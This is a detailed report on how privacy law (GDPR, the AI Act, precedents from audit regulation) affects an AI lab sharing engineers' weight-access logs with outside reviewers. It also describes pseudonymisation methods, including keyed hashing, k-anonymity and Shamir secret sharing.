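The table shows how these steps apply to the four engineers in Munich, assuming the hired auditor is based in the EU and keeps the data there.

| | Hired security auditor | Independent evaluator in the US | EU AI Office |
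|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Controller if it chooses its own evidence, otherwise processor | Controller | Public authority |
| Legal basis | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests | Legal obligation, after a formal request |
| Notice to staff | Required | Required, including the transfer | Not required for a specific inquiry |
| Works agreement | Must allow the disclosure | Must allow the disclosure | Cannot block what the law requires |
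| Transfer route | None needed | Standard clauses, or the framework if certified | None needed |

The hired auditor is the easiest of the three reviewers to share logs with. The lab can invite the auditor to its office, show the logs on its own screen and reveal a name when the auditor needs it to assess a particular entry. The auditor leaves with findings and perhaps a few extracts with codes in place of names. The contract should forbid other uses of the data and set a date for deleting it. The weakness of this arrangement is that the auditor depends on the lab, which pays for the audit and can hire someone else next year.

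An independent evaluator would be more convincing to outsiders, but it has to meet the most conditions. The lab is not obliged to choose this evaluator, so it cannot argue in the balancing test that it had no alternative. It would have to explain why a European auditor could not answer the same question.

An engineer whose careless copying appears in the logs may also face worse consequences if the reviewer is an AI evaluator rather than an accountant. Evaluators and labs recruit from the same small field, so the evaluator's staff may know the engineer or later interview them for a job. A published report could also help readers identify the engineer, because a phrase such as "an engineer in the Munich office" might describe only four people. The evaluator may also want to keep the raw logs to defend its findings later, even if the lab has promised its works council to delete commands after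 six months.

The lab and the evaluator can avoid most of this by dividing the work. The evaluator writes the questions and decides how to sample the logs, and an auditor in Munich checks the originals and reports the answers. The evaluator could also send someone to Munich to look at the logs. No copy would leave the building, but it is uncertain whether this avoids a transfer, since the evaluator is still an American organization.

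The AI Office has powers that the other two lack. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for any information necessary to assess whether it complies with the act, including the duty to protect the model. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A provider that fails to comply, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine. Article 92 separately lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, with outside experts if it wishes. That power concerns access to the model, so a request for logs would more naturally come under Article 91.

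A request that names specific log fields gives the lab an explicit legal obligation, which the AI Act's general security duty does not. But the obligation falls on the provider, which is probably the parent company, so if the Munich subsidiary controls the staff data, it may have to rely on legitimate interests instead. The lab may also have to rely on legitimate interests for the six engineers in London, where the AI Act does not count as a legal obligation. It would very probably pass the balancing test in both places, because ignoring the request could harm the lab far more than the disclosure would harm the engineers. Transferring the London logs to Brussels is not an obstacle, because the UK treats EU institutions as a safe destination.

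The lab may still ask whether the AI Office needs names. The act allows for a structured dialogue before a formal request, and the lab can offer coded logs then. Officials must keep what they receive confidential, and they work under a data protection regulation much like the GDPR. If the lab volunteers the logs before anyone has requested them, it can't rely on a legal obligation to disclose them and has to justify the disclosure like any other.

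### How US inspectors gained access to European audit files

Accounting firms have faced a similar conflict. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, inspects firms that audit companies on US stock markets, including firms in Europe. Inspectors need to read audit files, which contain the names of auditors and of their clients' employees. A German firm risked breaking German law if it gave inspectors its files and losing its American business if it refused.

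The solution was to put a public authority between the PCAOB and the audit firms. The PCAOB signed cooperation agreements with European audit regulators to reduce the legal conflicts that firms faced at home, and in many cases it inspects firms jointly with the local regulator, according to its website. When Germany signed its first agreement, the board's chairman welcomed progress in "overcoming obstacles to conducting inspections in European Union member states" (Accounting Today's *PCAOB Strikes Deal with Germany on Audit Inspections*). Belgium's agreement was the last the board needed to inspect every registered firm in Europe that audits companies on US markets (Accounting Today's *PCAOB strikes deals with Belgian and French audit overseers*). A further agreement in March 2025 was its 18th with a European regulator, The Accountant reported.

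In addition to a cooperation agreement, the EU directive on audits requires the Commission to first find the American authorities adequate. Its current finding, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/1297* (2022), runs until the end of July 2028. That decision concerns audit supervision and does not replace the GDPR's transfer rules. To meet those rules, the regulators use Article 46(3)(b), which allows public bodies to agree on safeguards among themselves if the data protection authority approves.

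The EDPB reviewed the French agreement first, in *Stellungnahme 05/2021 zum Entwurf einer Verwaltungsvereinbarung über die Übermittlung personenbezogener Daten* (2021), and that agreement became the model for others. The UK's Financial Reporting Council has signed a separate agreement with the board under its own reading of the equivalent British rules.

The conditions are detailed. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2022), published a notice to inform the people concerned. In France, the data protection authority monitors the arrangement and can suspend transfers if the protection falls below the European level, according to the EFDPO's *European Data Protection Board*. The CTR-CSR's *Annexes to the Agreement between the College van toezicht op de bedrijfsrevisoren* (2021) show what the PCAOB promised Belgium:

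- It may pass the data on only to listed bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US attorney general, state prosecutors in criminal investigations and other financial regulators. They must keep it confidential.
- A person who believes that the board has mishandled her data can complain to a hearing officer. The officer works for the board but separately from the staff who requested the data, and the board cannot dismiss the officer without the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval. A decision in the person's favor binds the staff.
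- If she loses, she has 30 days to ask for a second review by a hearing officer from an outside organization.
- An internal oversight office with unrestricted access to the board's records can check whether the safeguards work, and the Belgian regulator can ask for such a check and receives the report.

These safeguards have limits. The board employs the first hearing officer and pays for the second, who considers only whether the first decision was arbitrary or contrary to the agreement. The list of onward recipients is also long, and it would matter most to lab engineers. On similar terms, a log sent from Munich to prove that a lab's controls work could reach an American prosecutor investigating one of the engineers.

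Approval can be slow. Germany's audit regulator applied on July 11, 2019, and the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) approved the agreement on February 27, 2026, more than six and a half years later. Apart from formal changes, the text was essentially the one the EDPB had accepted for France in 2021, according to the BfDI's *Adminstrative Agreement between Abschlussprüferaufsichtsstelle and the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2026). The commissioner's letter does not explain the delay. The German and US audit regulators already had a cooperation agreement, so inspections may have continued during the wait.

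A private AI evaluator cannot copy this arrangement directly, because Article 46(3)(b) is open only to public authorities and bodies. The PCAOB describes itself as a nonprofit corporation that is not an agency of the US government (PCAOB), but a statute created it and a federal commission oversees it. An evaluator with only a contract has neither a statutory basis nor federal oversight. If Congress gave an AI evaluator a comparable mandate, European authorities could negotiate with it as they did with the PCAOB. Until then, the lab can write the same promises into its contract with the evaluator: a closed list of onward recipients, an independent person to hear complaints and a right to check how the evaluator handles the data.

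### Does privacy law prevent outside review?

Privacy law forbids some requests for a lab's logs, partly restricts many, and allows a few. A lab that does not want to show its logs could cite privacy law against any of them. The table lists what a reviewer might ask for in Munich. The right-hand column is an inference from the rules above.

| Request | Legal position |
|---|---|
| The logging settings, alert rules and total numbers of copies and approvals | The GDPR does not apply if the figures identify nobody |
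| A test theft with a dummy model | The log concerns only the tester, who can agree to it |
| A coded extract from the access log | Allowed if the lab completes the steps for disclosure |
| The name behind one unexplained copy | Allowed on the same conditions, if the question cannot be answered without it |
| A year of logs with every name | Probably unlawful, because a reviewer rarely needs them all |
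| Recordings of whole desktops | Almost certainly unlawful to disclose, and probably to make |

Totals can identify people in a small office. If the lab reports three late-night copies in Munich and only one engineer there works late, her colleagues will know who made them. The lab can instead report one total for all three offices.

The lab is free to share everything in the first two rows, though it may have good reasons to refuse. Someone who knows the alert rules knows how to avoid setting off an alert, and the settings may reveal how the lab builds its models. A confidentiality agreement, or a visit on which the reviewer takes no copies, can often address these concerns about security and commercial secrecy, but no such agreement would make up for a missing legal basis under the GDPR.

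European law is also a weak excuse for withholding the logs of the 14 people in San Francisco, who are more than half of the people with weight access. The GDPR generally does not cover those logs as long as the Munich office does not help handle them. California requires a notice and, in practice, a contract that limits what the reviewer may do with the data. A lab could therefore let a reviewer examine the American logs in detail this year and work out the conditions for Munich and London in the meantime. If the same system serves all three offices, its flaws will probably show up in the American logs too.

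The incentives favor refusal. A lab that discloses too much risks a fine, a claim from its engineers and a dispute with the works council, while privacy law imposes no penalty for refusing a voluntary reviewer. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise refusal, even with nothing to hide. The first disclosure also takes preparation, including the notice, the contract, a talk with the works council and an assessment of American law. A lab that has done none of this when the reviewer arrives may be unable to disclose the logs that week, but it chose to wait, and could have included reviewers in the notice and the works agreement from the beginning.

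If a lab says that privacy law prevents it from sharing logs, the reviewer can ask which log field is the problem, which office it comes from and which rule forbids its disclosure. A lab with a real obstacle should be able to explain it in a few sentences, for example that the works agreement in Munich allows only coded extracts, and offer an alternative, such as having an auditor check the logs on site. If the lab cannot name the rule, the reviewer should report that the lab declined to provide the logs, not that the law prevented it.

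## Hiding identities in logs while keeping them useful to a reviewer

An outside reviewer can often work with a log that uses codes instead of names, and the sample agreement for Munich relies on such codes. How well the codes protect an engineer depends on how the lab makes them, what else the log contains, and who can turn a code back into a name.

### Replacing names with codes

Replacing each username with its hash lets a reviewer follow one account through the log, but it doesn't hide the name from someone who has a list of the lab's usernames. A hash function is a public formula that turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length, and the same username always produces the same string. Nobody can calculate the name from the string, but anyone with the lab's 24 usernames can hash each one and compare the results with the log. Mixing a random number into each name before hashing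 doesn't help if the number is included with the log, because the guesser can mix it in too.

A secret key solves this problem. The lab combines each username with a long random number that it keeps to itself and hashes the two together. Someone with the staff list would now have to guess the key as well, and a 256-bit key has more possible values than any computer could try. In practice the lab would proceed as follows:

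1. It generates the key and stores it apart from the logs, ideally in a device that calculates codes without ever revealing the key.
2. It replaces the username in each entry before any analyst sees the entry.
3. It uses the same key on the list of approvals, so that the two lists still match.
4. It searches the other fields for the username, which tends to turn up again in file paths, device names and commands.
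5. It recalculates all the codes with a second key before giving an extract to an outside reviewer.

The fifth step follows advice that ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* drew from European guidelines. If the reviewer's copy leaks, nobody can use its codes to find the same person in the lab's own logs.

The lab must also decide how long each person keeps the same code. With a permanent code, a reviewer can see that one account made 300 small transfers over a year. But anyone who recognizes the engineer behind a single entry can then trace her logged activity for the whole year. *PEEPLL* (Zimmer, Burkert and colleagues, 2019) describes codes for event logs with "limited linkability," which restricts how many entries an analyst can connect to the same person. A lab could change its codes every month. To help the reviewer detect slow theft, it could also report the largest amount of data that any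 one account moved during the year.

### Why four engineers are hard to hide

If only one of the four Munich engineers has night duty this month, an entry that shows a code instead of a name, the Munich office and 2 a.m. identifies her to anyone who knows the rota. That person can then recognize her in every other entry with the same code.

The first test for anonymous data in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026, is that no combination of details belongs to just one person. The guidelines give the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. The more details a record contains, the harder this test is to pass. This is a problem for access logs because all the entries under one code form a single large record. Even if each entry looks ordinary, perhaps only one of the 24 people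 has a gap every second Tuesday.

A common remedy is k-anonymity, which requires the visible details in every row to match at least *k* people. *Mapping Risks to Policy Mitigations for Enterprise Surveillance* (Paes, 2026) recommends it for monitoring insiders. If the log shows the office, *k* is at most four for Munich entries and one for those made at night. If the log omits the office, and two people in London and five in San Francisco also work some nights, a night entry could belong to any of eight people.

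If the lab deletes the office field, it also has to convert the times to local time. Servers often record universal time, in which a San Francisco engineer who works from 9 to 5 in winter appears to work from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. A reader could work out the office from those hours.

Overlapping totals can also reveal individuals' data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total, and another report shows that the five on one team earn €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. A lab could similarly reveal that an engineer made four copies if it reported 31 copies for all 24 people and later a corrected figure of 27 that left out that engineer, who had resigned. The lab should set the groups before the review and avoid publishing totals for groups that overlap.

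Reporting on a large group doesn't protect its members' privacy if they all did the same thing. The EDPB describes a manager who learns that the whole team answered a survey and that nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5, so he knows that every member is critical. If a report states that all ten European engineers broke the copying rule, replacing their names with codes doesn't hide that each of them broke it.

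### What to leave out, and what it costs

The table shows one way to prepare a coded extract for an outside reviewer.

| Field | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Username | A code that changes monthly | Patterns that extend over several months |
| Office | Nothing | Whether one office is more careless than the others |
| Time | The week, and day, evening or night in local time | The exact order of events |
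| Source address | Office, known home connection or unfamiliar | Where an unfamiliar connection came from |
| File | A number for each model | Whether the person's project required that model |
| Command | Read, copy, export or delete | Unusual options hidden in the full command |
| Destination | Approved server or other | Which other server received the data |
| Amount of data | The exact figure | Nothing |

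The lab can make up for some of these losses. A reviewer wants exact times mainly to check that approval came before the copy, so the lab can instead give the interval between the two, such as approval 40 minutes before the copy or three hours after it. To allow some comparison between offices, the lab can give one total for the 14 people in San Francisco and another for the 10 in Europe.

Losing the addresses and destinations matters more, because a reviewer with the coarse version can test whether the lab's controls work but cannot investigate a theft. The lab's own investigators still can, because they keep the full log. The reviewer also has to trust the lab's labels, since the lab decides which servers count as approved. A reviewer should therefore ask for the list of approved servers, which contains no personal data.

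Even the exact amount of data moved could reveal an identity. If only one training job ever moved 1.37 terabytes, everyone who worked on it will recognize the figure. Rounding to the nearest tenth of a terabyte would solve this in most cases, and a reviewer looking for stolen models would lose little useful detail.

### Splitting control over the names

Someone must be able to turn a code back into a name so the lab can act on a theft. The sample agreement gives this power to one person outside the security team, who might look up a colleague out of curiosity or be on vacation when a model is stolen. The lab could instead divide the power among three keyholders: the security lead, the data protection officer and a member of the works council. Recovering a name would require any two of them.

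The method is Shamir secret sharing, which relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line starts. The lab chooses the slope at random and gives each keyholder the height of the line at a different point.

In a small example, the secret is 42 and the slope is 17. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so the numbers start again at 0 after 96.

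| Keyholder | Point | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security lead | 1 | 42 + 17 | 59 |
| Data protection officer | 2 | 42 + 34 | 76 |
| Works council member | 3 | 42 + 51 | 93 |

If the security lead and the council member combine their shares, 59 and 93, they find that the line rises by 34 over two steps, so its slope is 17. One step back from 59 is 42. The data protection officer and the council member get the same result from 76 and 93. The difference is 17, and two steps back from 76 is 42.

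The security lead learns nothing about the secret from 59 alone. Every secret from 0 to 96 is still possible, because exactly one slope fits each. If the secret were 80, for example, the slope would be 76, since 80 + 76 = 156 and 156 − 97 = 59. Without the modulus, a keyholder who knew the slope was positive could rule out every secret above 59. A real system replaces 97 with a prime number about 80 digits long, so that nobody can find the secret by trying every value.

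If the lab split a single master key, two keyholders who reconstructed it to look up one person could look up all 24. It is better to encrypt each name with its own key and split each key separately. With monthly codes, this means 288 keys a year, which a computer can easily manage. Some methods also let two keyholders decrypt one entry together without assembling the key.

If any two of the three keyholders can identify someone, the security lead and the data protection officer can do so without the council member, which a council may dislike. But if all three had to agree, a single keyholder who was absent or under suspicion could block an investigation. The data protection officer should only check for a documented reason, because the GDPR bars the officer from tasks that create a conflict of interest, such as running the investigation.

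Splitting control does not have to slow down an emergency response, because the gateway can block an account by its code and stop the copying before anyone learns whose account it is. A bigger weakness is that the weight server needs the real username to let an engineer in, so its administrators may be able to read the name there whatever the keyholders decide. The lab should log that access as well.

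Biskup and Flegel, in *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection*, wanted to avoid relying on people or mechanisms outside the system. In their 2000 scheme, the codes in the log are the shares. Each suspicious event gives the analyst another share of the user's identity, and the analyst can calculate that identity without anyone's approval, but only after collecting enough shares. In the example above, the first suspicious entry would carry the share 59 and the second 76, which together reveal 42.

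However, a count of events cannot replace judgment. If the 60 false alerts a year fall at random on 24 people, each person gets 2.5 on average, and a system with a threshold of five would expose two or three innocent people a year. A thief who copied a whole model at once would cause only one event, so the designer would have to give serious events several shares.

The threshold also fits poorly with the German rulings, which require concrete facts before an employer starts secret monitoring. A lab could combine the two by having the threshold trigger a request to the keyholders, who would then look at the facts. Flegel, Raabe and Wacker (2009), in *Technischer Datenschutz für IDS und FDS durch Pseudonymisierung*, proposed using codes to reconcile intrusion and fraud detection with the limits on monitoring employees' performance and behavior.

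### Showing the log in stages

A reviewer checking whether anyone copied weights without approval last year, for example, can start with the least revealing data and ask for more only if a question remains open.

The lab first provides totals of 412 copies and 409 approvals. At least three copies therefore lacked approval, and more did if staff left any approvals unused.

Next, the reviewer receives the coded entries for copies and approvals. Five copies have no matching approval, and two approvals have no matching copy. The lab can explain four of the five copies without naming anyone. Three were automatic backups, and the approval form for the fourth listed the wrong model number.

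That leaves one copy. Two keyholders recover the name, and the reviewer views the full record on a screen at the lab to check whether this person was among the 20 whom the policy allows to make copies. The reviewer's notes use only the code, and no file leaves the building. The reviewer has learned one of the 24 people's names. If she works in Munich, the sample agreement requires the lab to tell her and the council beforehand.

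The reviewer has to choose which events to examine in the last stage, or the lab could pick harmless ones. The lab also prepares the extracts, so it could leave out an embarrassing entry. To guard against this, the lab can send the reviewer a hash of the full log every night, mixed with a random number that it keeps secret until the review. The reviewer can then hash the original log again on the premises with the same number. If anyone has changed or deleted an entry since that night, the two hashes will differ.

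This does not show whether the original log was complete. To test that, the reviewer can have someone copy a dummy model on dates unknown to the people preparing the extract, then look for those copies among the coded entries. A missing copy would be strong evidence that the log or the extract has gaps.

The lab could also give one person two codes to hide that she had exceeded her limit. To check for this, the reviewer can ask for the number of codes in use each month and compare it with the number of people who have weight access.

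### Where redacting session recordings fails

Identities are harder to hide in session recordings than in logs because they can appear anywhere on the screen. If the gateway stores the session as text, software can replace the username wherever it occurs, including in the prompt that many servers display at the start of every line, but it will probably miss a nickname in a file name. Comments in German would narrow the 24 people down to a few, and colleagues may recognize an engineer by her shortcuts or by a command she always mistypes.

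Video is harder to redact than text, since the software first has to recognize the letters in each image. A 40-minute session recorded at one image per second consists of 2,400 images. Software that finds the username in 99.9 percent of them will still leave it visible in two or three, and a single image is enough to identify the person. The lab should cover names with solid boxes, because people can sometimes reconstruct blurred text. Somebody also has to check the result against the original, so one more person sees the unredacted recording.

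Redaction can also destroy evidence. If an engineer copied a model to her own folder, the destination includes her username, and redacting it keeps the reviewer from seeing that the folder was hers. A label such as "user's own folder" would preserve that fact without naming her.

A written extract of the commands and output in the minutes around a flagged event is enough to answer most questions. If the reviewer has to see the screen, the lab should show the original clip on its premises, under the same conditions as any other named record. This is more honest than relying on redaction, which probably won't hide the person's identity.

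### What commercial tools offer

Labs can buy some of this instead of building it all. DTEX (2023), a vendor of insider-risk software, advertises a patented technique that collects limited metadata and replaces identifiers with codes, which a risk team can reverse "when warranted." It also advises customers to keep the databases separate and protect them from unauthorized access. In a small team, an analyst can still recognize a colleague's habits and be biased, so DTEX overstates when it claims that removing identifiers eliminates the risk of bias.

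In the Forcepoint and Microsoft products that Christl studied, codes were optional, so the protection depended on the employer's settings. Some of the products' other functions also weaken that protection. Microsoft promised that Sentinel would help organizations understand whether a suspicious user was a "disgruntled employee who just got passed over for a promotion." In an office of 60 people, that description would identify someone about as well as a name.

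A lab that buys one of these products should find out who can switch the codes off. If a single administrator can do it in a settings menu, dividing a key among three people adds little protection.

### Whether a coded log is still personal data

A coded log remains personal data for the lab, but whether it is personal data for the reviewer is less clear. If it were anonymous to the reviewer, the GDPR would not apply to the reviewer's use of it, so the reviewer would need no legal basis and could keep the data indefinitely.

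The leading case is the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on whether they should receive compensation. In June 2019 it sent 1,104 of these comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each had a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could link the codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed.

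On September 4, 2025, the CJEU rejected the supervisor's view that coded data is always personal data for everyone. Such data may be non-personal for a recipient if the recipient cannot reverse the coding while the data is under its control, and the coding actually prevents it from identifying people by other means, such as comparing the data with other information. The court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions.

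The SRB still lost on the privacy notice. The duty to name recipients applies when an organization collects the data, and at that point the SRB could identify the people involved. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but the Court reads their definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's. The example lab must therefore mention outside reviewers in its notice, even if those reviewers will see only codes.

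In its draft guidelines on anonymization, the EDPB argues that a processor must adopt the controller's perspective, so data that is personal for the lab is also personal for a reviewer it hires to act on its instructions. If this is right, the SRB ruling does not help such a reviewer. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) called the position striking because the SRB case itself concerned data shared with a processor.

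An independent evaluator can rely on its own perspective, but it would have trouble meeting the Court's conditions. Some of its staff may know the engineers, and professional networking sites may show who works in Munich. Staged disclosure adds another problem. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court treated internet addresses as personal data for a website operator that had legal means of identifying users with the internet provider's help. An evaluator whose contract entitles it to the names behind flagged events is in a similar position, and it cannot know in advance which events it will flag.

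The EDPB's understanding of identification also weakens the evaluator's position. Under it, identifying people means distinguishing them from others so that someone can treat them differently, even without knowing their names. An evaluator does this when it flags a staff member's code and triggers an investigation. The evaluator could reply that it is assessing the lab's controls and not any individual. That argument is reasonable for a table of approvals and copies, but less so for a year of one person's activity.

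The EDPB regards a contract clause forbidding the evaluator to identify anyone as only a supplement to technical measures, because the lab and the evaluator can change or ignore it. The Court accepts that a method of identification may not count if the law prohibits it, but the EDPB does not treat a contract as law.

The EDPB appeared more accepting of contracts in a letter of May 5, 2026, about plans to make Google share search data with competitors. A lawyer saw a conflict between that letter and the draft guidelines (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*). But Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, called the comments "highly contextual" and warned that the measures might not be sufficient elsewhere. The European Commission can impose binding measures on Google under the EU's Digital Markets Act, while a lab and an evaluator have only their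 contract to rely on.

According to the EDPB, a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. If one engineer in a small office is identifiable, such as the one on night duty in Munich, the evaluator must treat all the entries in the extract as personal data unless it handles that engineer's entries separately.

A coded log will therefore usually be personal data in the reviewer's hands. The most likely exception is a short extract without office or exact times, given to an evaluator that has no right to names and no connection to the staff. Totals for all three offices are safer still. These conclusions are provisional because the consultation on the draft closed only on October 30, though Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) noted that much of the EDPB's draft text usually survives consultation. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines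 on anonymisation* reported that the EDPB opposed a Digital Omnibus plan to write parts of the SRB ruling into the GDPR.

Codes are worth using even if the data remains personal. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) cover this situation. According to Taylor Wessing's summary, *EDPB at a glance* (2025), an organization has to replace or delete the identifiers and store the information that reverses the codes separately. It can also define a "pseudonymisation domain" (discussed in Stalla-Bourdillon's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*, 2025), the setting in which nobody should be able to connect the data with a particular person. For the example lab, the domain would include the two analysts and the reviewer, but not the keyholders.

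In return, codes make it easier to rely on legitimate interests and to show that a new use is compatible with the original purpose, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*. Whether a log can be disclosed depends mainly on these points. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025) observed that the EDPB guidelines leave open how to measure whether coding is effective in practice. The guidelines also date from before the SRB ruling, and the EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version.

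The rules for sending coded data to a recipient who cannot identify anyone in it are also unsettled. Participants at an event held by the EDPB (2026) asked about the legal basis for such a disclosure. The EDPB's draft requires the sender to keep treating the data as personal and to meet all its GDPR duties. A lab that sends a coded extract from Munich to an American evaluator should therefore still have a legal basis and a valid transfer route.
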